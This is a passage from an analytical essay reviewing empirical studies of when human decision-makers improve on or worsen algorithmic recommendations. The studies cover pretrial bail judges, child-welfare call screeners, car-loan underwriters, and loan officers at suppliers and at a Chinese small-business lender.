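This is less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm. The 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one point, and because the jailed group is small, adding one point would raise the implied 9% to almost 15%, about the same as for the people who went free. The 69% therefore has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90%. Other ways of extrapolating also give results close to the 90%. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed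 the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they replaced the city's simple points system with a modern machine-learning model, 95% did worse.

The ranking of judges was fairly stable, so it probably reflects skill more than luck. When a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher than the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was 0.69 points higher on average.

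### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm from the rest. The rest, the better group, is therefore somewhat broader than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Its members still had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the worse group's were 3.5 points above.

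The better judges overrode the scores no less often than the others. Both groups released about the same share of defendants at each score and gave similar weight to the facts that go into the score. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Police work was the only background characteristic that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

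The groups differed in how they used private information. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the facts that the algorithm also had. Following those predicted decisions would have led to nearly the same misconduct in both groups, slightly more than under the algorithm. The better judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones and the worse judges' were worse, so whatever else they took from the file helped the first group and hurt the second.

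The worse judges were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to a pretrial officer's warnings, which were more predictive. After a hearing for someone arrested for a homicide or similar crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate didn't fall. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and less to race.

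As with clinicians' interviews, having private information was not enough to improve decisions. Nearly all of these judges had the same extra facts, and for most of them, those facts made their decisions worse.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They ordered drug and alcohol conditions about 9 percentage points more often than the worse judges and supervision about 13 points more often, while the worse judges relied more on money bail. Treatment or supervision might prevent some misconduct. Because the comparison treats every kind of release alike, that effect would look like better choices about whom to release.

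### A better judge, or a badly placed cutoff

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems to contradict these results. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of American jurisdictions use, in a random selection of cases. They went against its recommendation in about 30% of cases, mostly by being more lenient, and seeing it didn't make their decisions more accurate. The score alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made classification worse.

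Much of the contradiction may come from where the score's designers and the county set the cutoff for recommending cash bail. In cases where judges didn't see the recommendation, they set cash bail 25% of the time, while the recommendation would have been cash bail in 36.5% of those cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail for someone who would have behaved well as an error. If the extra people facing bail each had a 30% chance of misconduct, setting bail for 100 of them would avoid about 30 errors and create about 70. A score can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if the cutoff is too low.

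Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the effect of the cutoff from their comparison, whereas the Wisconsin trial's comparison included it. Both results can be right, because a judge who is worse than a score at ranking defendants may still reduce error by overriding recommendations that are too strict. The places and the scores also differ, so the cutoff may not fully explain the different results. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a court gives enough weight to preventing misconduct.

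The same applies to an AI agent whose threshold for refusing an expense claim is too low. A clerk could improve the results just by approving more claims, even if the clerk were no better than the agent at telling good claims from bad ones. Raising the threshold would have the same effect at lower cost.

### When judges follow recommendations more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American policy institute, compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release defendants with judges who seldom did. They found that 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges with high follow rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, but recidivism rates did not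 differ between the two groups.

That comparison is evidence about error because it covers everyone assigned to a judge, whether or not the judge released them. The stricter judges detained more people, apparently without measurably reducing crime. But the comparison doesn't identify which overrides were mistaken, and recidivism doesn't include missed court dates. Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. When judges departed from the recommendations, they often weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the score does.

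Judges in New York City often disagreed with the city's risk tool, but the data don't show who was right. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023. The tool, which predicts only whether someone will return to court, recommended release on recognizance (without bail or supervision) for 88% of defendants.

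| Most serious charge | Judges followed a recommendation to release | Judges followed a recommendation not to release on recognizance |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always followed the tool's recommendations for caution but often overrode its recommendations to release. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx and between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

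Goh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judges had looked at the recommendations, so some of these departures may not be overrides. Of the people who were recommended for release and whom judges released, 90% attended every court date, which is some evidence that the recommendations were sound. But that figure excludes the people whom judges held on bail despite a recommendation of release, and they might have had worse attendance.

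Another estimate comes closer to measuring error. According to the Davis Vanguard, an online news outlet, an analysis of violent-felony cases in New York projected a 16% risk of missing court for people for whom judges set bail or ordered detention, compared with 13% for people they released. If bail is meant for people likely to miss court, judges were barely distinguishing them from the others. But the projection uses only charges and criminal history, so it would miss anything that only the judges knew.

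### Recommendations and blame

How often people override a system depends partly on how it presents its output. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the Kentucky law of June 2011 to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges there could already see whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. The law only added a recommendation and left the risk calculation unchanged. Before the law, about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

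After the law, decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had previously used in about 80% of cases. With this change accounted for, the recommendation alone raised these decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cutoff. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on misdemeanor charges with no risk factors, for whom the risk level gave judges no new information.

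Albright argues that when the legislature recommends release, it takes on part of the blame for a bad outcome. People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. On this account, judges make some overrides to protect themselves, and those overrides have little to do with what they believe about the defendant. Albright measured changes in decisions, so the result doesn't show whether the new decisions were more accurate.

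Blame can't be the only explanation, because the judges in Angelova's city released more than half of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. Recommendations also often have less effect than they did in Kentucky. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in courts and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

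Kentucky later took judges out of some cases altogether, which is the closest parallel to routing in these courts. Between 2013 and 2017 the state phased in automatic release for low-risk people charged with certain minor offences, and judges decided only the remaining cases. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that eligible defendants spent about 42% fewer hours in jail. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests was not distinguishable from zero. Defendants spent 26 fewer days in detention for each additional missed court date.

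Those figures describe the easy cases that judges no longer saw. One aim of the program was to save resources for higher-risk cases, but Albright used the cases that still went to judges as the comparison group. So the study can't show whether judges decided those cases better when they had fewer to handle. Angelova and colleagues don't answer that question either, since they studied each judge's whole caseload.

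The program's results also suggest that their benchmark may overstate how much misconduct an automatic system would prevent if it released people without money bail. Among Kentucky defendants who no longer had to pay money bail, 12% of those who would otherwise have come to court missed a date. More than a third of the released defendants in Angelova's city had financial conditions on their release, and money bail may have a similar effect there.

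### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at resisting a faulty algorithm than most judges were at improving on a working one. Call screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

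Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault fed incorrect values into the model, often zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed score with the one the model should have produced for 11,802 reports.

The screeners gave the tool some weight. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

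Screeners coped well when the displayed score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have been mandatory had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake. This may be partly because the need for a supervisor's approval made it harder to override a high score than a low one.

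As in the earlier example, these cases were hard for the model but not for the screeners. The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which showed a family's real history even when the model had received a zero. They also knew how to read those records because they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the extra information and this experience helped, and they leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

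This is evidence that people can notice when an algorithm has the wrong facts. It doesn't show that they predict better than an algorithm with the right facts, because the study compared their decisions with the correctly computed score, not with what later happened to the child. There is also some evidence from outcomes. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, against 15% of the rest. But nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners dropped, so selective labels are a problem here too. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the study looked back at past decisions without controlling what screeners saw.

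A miscalculated recommendation can still influence people's decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which mistakes in calculating sentencing recommendations changed the sentences judges gave.

### Aims that the score leaves out

A defender of the judges could say that misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, is the wrong measure. A judge might accept a slightly higher risk of misconduct and release a parent because jail would harm the children. Researchers who count only misconduct would record that release as a bad prediction.

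*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. A risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, but a judge also needs to know what bail would change. Some high-risk defendants would commit a crime without bail but not with it. Others would commit one either way, so setting bail for them does harm and brings no benefit. A risk score doesn't distinguish between these groups, so a judge who could would have good reason to depart from the recommendation. In the paper's Utah trial, however, most departures were towards more bail. Cases where judges set cash bail despite a recommendation of release made up 52.7% of all cases when judges weren't shown the recommendation, and 46.1% when they were.

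Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of the objection. The law in the city they studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges might pursue other aims anyway. If judges cared mainly about violent crime, they should have done well when the researchers counted only violent crime, but they didn't. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

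Another possibility is that judges deliberately favour some groups, such as the young. Such a judge should do worse than the algorithm overall but match it among defendants of the same age. Angelova and colleagues compared defendants within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

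These tests miss some aims, such as releasing parents for their children's sake, so the true share of mistaken judges could be somewhat below 90%. But it is hard to name an aim that would justify detaining more people for a few shifts because a stranger committed a violent crime, or detaining someone for having no telephone number.

In New York, other aims may explain much of the disagreement. Judges followed only 11% of recommendations to release people on firearms charges, compared with 48% for violent-felony assault, which suggests they were concerned about public safety. State law doesn't allow judges to set bail for that reason, but it does require them to consider a long list of factors, including whether the alleged offence involved serious harm.

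The objection is much stronger where the other aims are legitimate. The Allegheny County screeners were supposed to consider things that the score left out, such as whether the county had recently investigated the family and how many investigators were available, so dropping a high-scoring case was not necessarily a mistake. The same is true at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims and a score often covers only some of them. Angelova and colleagues say that their method would be hard to apply there, because a higher rate of reoffending could result from a poor prediction or a deliberate choice.

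## Car loans assigned at random to people or software

A lender has simpler aims than a court, since it mostly wants borrowers to repay with interest. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car lender whose experiment avoided the selective-labels problem that complicates research on bail. From 2013 the lender assigned each loan application at random, with equal chances, to a human underwriter (an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms) or to software that did the same job alone. Because both drew on the same pool of applicants, the researchers could compare the resulting loans without guessing how refused applicants would have behaved.

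### How people and software priced loans

The lender bought its loans from car dealers. When a customer needed credit, the dealer sent the application to several lenders, compared their offers and chose the best. Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans, split about evenly between people and software. The loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records. The average interest rate was about 19%, and 23% of borrowers defaulted.

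People and software worked from much the same facts, such as the applicant's credit score, income and past bankruptcies, and the age and value of the car. Both decided whether to make an offer and at what price. Jansen and colleagues note that the human underwriters sometimes also had private information about a customer from dealers. But they combined the facts more crudely, following guidelines that sorted loans into a few risk tiers and gave everyone in a tier the same interest rate. The software put the facts into an equation that estimated the risk of default.

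The researchers calculated the profit on each loan by subtracting what the lender had paid for it from the present value of everything the lender got back, then dividing by what it had paid. Many loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers estimated future payments and defaults on those loans with a model trained on more than 15 years of loans from before the experiment.

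Loans assigned to people earned a profit of 26.4%, and those assigned to software earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The software's loans were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction. The result doesn't depend on estimates for unfinished loans, since the profit gap was 2.8 points among loans that had already ended. Higher interest rates don't fully explain the gap either. The software's rates were 0.44 points higher, which should make a loan harder to repay, yet its borrowers defaulted less often.

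### Where people fell behind

The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* says that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and that people did much worse on risky and complex ones while the software's results stayed fairly stable. The estimates by credit score from Jansen and colleagues show the pattern:

| Borrower's credit score | Profit on people's loans | Profit on software's loans | Gap in points |
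|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 24.3% | 28.4% | 4.1 |
| Second quarter | 25.8% | 28.6% | 2.8 |
| Third quarter | 26.8% | 28.9% | 2.1 |
| Highest quarter | 27.5% | 29.4% | 1.9 |

"Similarly" slightly overstates how well the people did, since they were behind even with the safest borrowers. Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into nine groups by credit score and by debt relative to income, and the software was ahead in all nine. Its lead ranged from 1.8 to 5.3 points and was largest for people with low scores and high debts.

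The researchers distinguished a loan's complexity from its risk, because a borrower who is almost certain to default is very risky but easy to predict. They defined complexity as the expected size of the error in a model's prediction of default. If a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and the model predicts 10%, the prediction will be off by 0.1 if the borrower repays and by 0.9 if not, which averages 0.18 across many such borrowers. At a 50% chance, the average error is 0.5.

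To measure how hard default was to predict, the researchers compared a model's predictions with what happened to loans made between 1997 and 2012, and estimated how the size of the error varied with the features of the loan, the borrower and the car. They used those estimates to give every loan in the experiment an expected error. Low credit scores, older cars and loans that were large relative to the car's value made default harder to predict, while a past bankruptcy made it easier.

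The experiment is unusually relevant to escalation because complexity defined this way picks out roughly the same loans as a routing signal based on confidence would. The software's lead grew with complexity even after the researchers controlled for the predicted chance of default, which itself made no clear difference to the lead once they controlled for complexity.

### Limited attention or a conflict of interest

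Jansen and colleagues propose two reasons why people did worse. Underwriters may struggle to weigh many facts at once, and their interests may differ from the lender's. The evidence for the second reason is more direct.

Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion of the paper, notes that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter got the contract only if the dealer accepted the offer, which was a reason to offer low rates. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required the underwriter to get an exception and charge more, which made the offer less competitive. An underwriter who wanted the contract would therefore prefer to keep such a loan just under the limit.

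People's loans did cluster just under the 125% limit, and within three years those loans defaulted 6.5 percentage points more often than people's loans at nearby ratios. The software's loans showed no such increase. The gap in profit between people's loans and the software's was 7.5 points just under the limit and 2.3 points nearby. Underwriters would have had a reason to lend to these borrowers even if they had known exactly how risky they were, so better judgment wouldn't fix the problem.

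The evidence for limited attention comes mainly from the finding about complexity, with weaker support from the interest rates. The rates people set departed slightly more than the software's from what the loan's features would predict. Much of that variation was probably noise rather than useful information from dealers, since people's loans earned less.

Indarte points out that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case a conflict of interest could produce the same pattern. To help separate the two explanations, one could check whether the clustering under 125% was stronger among complex loans and whether people beat the software at maximizing their own pay. Some of what looks like limited attention may also come from guidelines to charge different borrowers in the same risk tier the same rate.

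If hard cases are escalated to someone who earns no commission, such as a clerk on a fixed salary who reviews expense claims, the part of the gap that came from incentives may not carry over, though the part that came from weighing many facts at once probably would.

### Escalating the complex loans

The condition from the opening section applies to profit as well as accuracy. If each of the four credit-score groups accounted for the same amount of lending, software that handled every loan would have earned about 28.8%. Sending the lowest-scoring quarter to human underwriters would have reduced that to 27.8%. On $100 million of loans, the lender would have made about $1 million less profit, losing more than a third of what it gained by automating everything.

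Sending the quarter of applications with the highest credit scores to people instead would have cost about half as much. As in the 1,000-case example, people did the least harm on the easy cases, although here they didn't improve on the software in any group. This calculation uses credit score as a stand-in for complexity, but the direct measure of complexity shows the same pattern.

However, the lender assigned loans at random instead of having the software pass on hard cases, and the researchers worked out afterwards which loans were complex. Under a real routing rule, the underwriters would have had fewer applications, so they might have spent longer on each one or phoned the dealer more often. They would also have known that the software's assessment was uncertain. Any of these could have improved their performance on complex loans. But to justify escalation in the lowest-scoring group,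 they would have had to close a gap of 4.1 points, which is larger than the difference between their own results on the worst and best borrowers.

Indarte also points out that the researchers had no data on refused applicants, which would have helped confirm that the assignment was random. Indarte adds that software might do worse where more of the relevant information is missing from the file, as with loans to small businesses.

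### Lending after the pandemic began

The experiment's data end before the COVID-19 pandemic, so they cover only years in which past loans were a good guide to new ones. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened when past loans stopped being a good guide, at lenders whose software approves some applications, refuses others and refers the rest to a credit analyst. The software usually refers an application because the terms fall outside its limits or the data are inconsistent. The analyst decides from the file and the lender's guidelines, without fully seeing why the software referred the case.

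Khoei used sudden changes, at certain credit scores, in how often the software decided alone. Comparing all the automated loans with all the referred ones would be misleading, since the software decides the cleaner applications itself. At Nissan's lending arm, the share of automated loans jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A borrower who scores 719 is much like one who scores 721 but is more likely to get a human underwriter. If the default rate also jumps at the cutoff, the change of underwriter is a plausible cause.

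Khoei applied this to about 180,000 loans for new cars, made between 2018 and 2022 to borrowers within 20 points of a cutoff. Before the pandemic, loans underwritten by software and by people did not default at significantly different rates. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to the rate on human-underwritten ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months of the loan, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months.

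The later version of *When Models Fail*, which uses a larger sample, supports the claim that people matched software before the pandemic and pulled ahead afterwards. A July 2025 draft made a broader claim, that software led before the pandemic and people led afterwards. But that draft used only 13,924 loans, and the software's early lead was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 14.3-point estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about six points. Crossing a cutoff changed the underwriter for only a small share of borrowers, so the method divides a jump in defaults of roughly one percentage point by that share. The estimate can't describe automated loans in general either. Software approved about a third of the loans in this sample, and only 2.7% of all the loans defaulted within three years, so at most about 8% of the automated loans defaulted in that time.

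### Changed conditions or complexity

Khoei's design comes close to holding complexity fixed while conditions change. The cutoffs didn't change, and borrowers' incomes, co-signers and verification of employment didn't shift measurably between the two kinds of underwriting. If people were useful mainly because some loans are complex, they should have had an advantage before the pandemic too. The gap also narrowed again in later years, as we would expect if lenders retrained their software on newer data.

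Khoei found a similar pattern when comparing lenders that automate almost everything, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, with lenders that mix software and people, such as Toyota and Ally. After the pandemic began, three-year defaults at the automated lenders rose by 2.6 points relative to the others. In the first year of a loan, the relative increase was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-median credit scores than for those above the median. In stable years, Jansen's underwriters had done worst with low scorers. If people helped most with the same kind of borrower after the shock, the complexity of the cases doesn't explain why they helped.

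However, I put less weight on the comparison between lenders than on the cutoffs, because other differences between the lenders probably contributed to the 2.6-point difference. The mixed lenders already automated about three-quarters of their loans before the pandemic. Human underwriting of the remaining quarter could account for all 2.6 points only if it reduced defaults on those loans by nearly 11 points, more than the mixed lenders' overall default rate of 8.3% before the pandemic.

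A change in the use of software also weakens the cutoff results. Khoei's summary figures imply that software approved about 28% of the loans near the cutoffs before the pandemic and about 41% afterwards. Some of the later automated loans may be ones that an analyst would previously have seen, so the rise in defaults could partly reflect looser automation rather than an outdated model.

It is also unclear what the analysts did better. Khoei suggests that they recognized that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. Both are good examples of private information, but the data don't include the analysts' reasoning. In the later version of the study, people lent less against each car than the software did after the pandemic began. But the estimated difference, 57% of the car's value, is too large to take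 literally, and in the earlier draft, loan terms hardly changed.

If the analysts only became more cautious with everyone, the lender could have gotten much of the benefit by tightening the software's limits, just as a court can move a badly placed cutoff. The analysts would still deserve credit for noticing that the limits needed to move. Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to human ones, which may have caused some of the extra defaults and offset part of their cost to the lender. Khoei measured defaults rather than profit. We also don't know how many good borrowers the analysts turned away, because repayment is observed only for approved loans.

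Changed conditions seem a better reason than complexity to involve people in lending, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the experimental evidence against escalating complex loans. Changed conditions are also harder to build into a routing rule, because a model trained before the pandemic could give a hotel worker's application the same confidence score in April 2020 as it would have a year earlier.

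Lenders would also have needed people to take the extra cases. Khoei estimates that lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of their loans from software to human underwriters after the pandemic began. Khoei suggests that existing underwriters were already busy and new ones took too long to hire and train.

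## Loan officers with the final say over a credit model

In the car-loan experiment, either a person or the software decided each application, and neither saw the other's answer. Many lenders instead show a loan officer the model's recommendation and let the officer change it. The lender gains only if the officer's good changes earn more money than the bad ones lose, which is the same trade-off between corrections and false overrides described earlier.

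### Suppliers with a slider

A supplier that ships goods before being paid is lending to its customer and has to decide how much the customer may owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that subscribed to Credit2B-Billtrust, a company that pools payment records from many businesses. The company's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and turns the prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line.

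The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider, set to the recommended credit line, which they could move to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's scores and credit lines but could still lend more or less than it recommended. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, not people with a machine. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended lines by 18% more than the others did.

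They didn't lend more in total. They moved credit from some customers to others, and the typical increase was much larger than the typical cut. Afterwards, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. (The payment record is the better evidence, because a credit score is itself a prediction.)

All of the improvement in credit risk came from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The two groups of suppliers did about equally well with public companies and with private firms that had social media accounts. Lenders have traditionally considered nearly all small private firms hard to assess without a personal relationship. Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now assess many of these firms from other sources, so a person's knowledge helps only when almost no public information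 is available.

When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider made credit risk worse, but these suppliers also saw a larger rise in future orders. They may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win business. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so, like the judges' risk scores, it left out some of the decision-maker's aims.

Random assignment makes this the strongest of the lending studies on the effect of discretion. However, the study was short, and it covered trade credit, which differs from an ordinary loan because it comes with a sale. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

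### Half an hour with each applicant

Unlike the suppliers, who already knew many of their customers, a lender whose applicants are strangers has to pay someone to find out about them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that makes small loans to business owners and has tried three ways of deciding on loans. Loan officers decided from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. It also wanted to reach more kinds of small business.

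The process has four steps:

1. A customer officer, who works in sales, helps the applicant complete the application.
2. The model combines the application with more than 20,000 other variables and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusal.
3. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes.
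4. The loan officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often overrode the model, which had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. They set an average credit limit of about 162,000 yuan, compared with the model's 127,000. They also charged less interest than the model recommended (14.5% rather than 18.2%) and lent for eight months longer.

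The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned 12,109 yuan on the model's. On average, the officers' changes added profit equal to 0.21% of the amount lent. Their effect varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

### How much of the gain is real

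Nobody observed what these loans would have earned on the model's terms, and the average gain depends heavily on how Chen and colleagues estimated this. They assumed that a borrower with half the credit limit would borrow half as much and be just as likely to default.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the first assumption matters. The model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower took 100,000. The assumption is that the borrower would have taken only 50,000 under the model's limit. That would have earned the company 3,491 yuan, compared with 5,933 on the officer's terms, so the officer is credited with the extra 2,442. But the model's limit would have covered the whole 100,000. If the borrower had taken that much at the model's higher rate, the profit would have doubled to about 6,980 yuan, and the officer's changes would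 have cost the company about 1,050.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that each extra yuan of approved credit was associated with about 0.9 yuan of extra borrowing. But officers may have given higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more, so this association doesn't establish that the assumption is true.

The second assumption also tends to favour the officers. When the model recommended refusal, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. But they still based repayments on the actual borrower's, so the model gets only partial credit for refusing someone who later fails to pay. This probably matters less than it would elsewhere, since the company recovers nearly all the money it lends, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates.

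The data cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law doesn't let the company keep information about applicants it refuses. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm. The company told them that officers rarely reject an applicant the model has approved, so nearly all the missing cases are ones that both would have refused. If so, the officers mostly used their final say to approve people the model had turned down, and to lend them more.

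Much of the estimated gain came from lending larger amounts. As with a badly placed cutoff in court, the company might have gotten some of that gain by raising the model's limits, without paying for interviews. The estimate also leaves out the officers' pay. The study is more informative about when officers did better or worse, because an error in the estimated profit affects those comparisons only if it differs between the groups of loans being compared.

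### When officers added or lost value

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons as a record of what the officers had learned in the interviews. One officer, for example, wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of the notes by topic, and the researchers trained a language model on those to sort the rest. The table shows how much the officers' contribution to profit changed, in percentage points of the amount lent, when a loan had each feature.

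| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Note mentions support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Note explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Note is among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Note discusses the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
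| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

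Gains from information that is hard to codify were modest, at 3.5–7.5% of a standard deviation. Losses from conflicts of interest were larger, at 10–16%. Signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue ranged from 4% to 24%.

Sales pressure was common and harmful. The company shows each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind the usual pace made worse changes. If we apply the table's figure to the average gain of 0.21 points, officers added about 0.5 points to the loans they approved without this pressure and lost about 0.2 points on those they approved under it. The effect of a shared home province is also fairly convincing, because cases were assigned at random, so officers didn't choose whom they interviewed. A shared background might have helped an officer judge a borrower's character, but any such benefit was smaller than the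 harm from favouritism.

The largest effect in the table is for borrowers with loans elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion. The dashboard flags these borrowers, and officers should know that the model is better at working out how several debts interact, so the researchers think that officers who still make large changes must distrust it. Some certainly did, including one who told them that "we have better judgement than the model." But the officers may have found these loans harder, which would match the American car lender, where human underwriters fell furthest behind the software on complex loans. Similarly, an officer might ask for a document again because the case is confusing.

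Fatigue had smaller effects, and the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers inferred tiredness from the time of day and the date. The busiest hours were 10–11 a.m. and 4–5 p.m. Officers who rush or approve the easy cases first could produce the same result.

When the researchers assumed instead that each borrower would take the same amount under any limit that allowed it, most of the results weakened. Two of the five measures of hard-to-codify information and one of the four measures of aversion and fatigue remained statistically significant. All three measures of conflicting interests remained significant, so the study's evidence is firmest on incentives.

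### Paying officers for good loans

Until July 2024, the company had no formal rule for assessing officers. They knew that loan quality mattered but had more reason to think about volume. From July 1, the company assessed officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

Afterwards, what officers learned about family support and business prospects added more to profit. A shared home province and a remote sales office no longer had a clear negative effect. But falling behind colleagues reduced profit more, perhaps because half of the assessment still depended on volume. Officers also lost more when lending to borrowers with several loans and when asking for documents again. The signs of fatigue became significant only in the second half of the year.

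Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were more accountable for defaults worked harder and trusted the model less. But the pay rule applied to everyone at once, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the rule may not explain all of these changes.

Better incentives don't always make people rely less on a model. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025) in which paying people for performance made them rely more on an algorithm's advice when estimating Airbnb prices. The participants had no career as price experts to defend, which may explain part of the difference.

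Some biases also persist when officers see a better prediction. At a Chinese company that lends against cars, borrowers from outside the area got smaller loans relative to the car's value than local borrowers did. Chen, Dong and colleagues found in *Does FinTech Reduce Human Biases?* that showing officers a credit score had no effect on this gap, but replacing the officers' decision with the algorithm's reduced it.

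### Disagreeing at the right time

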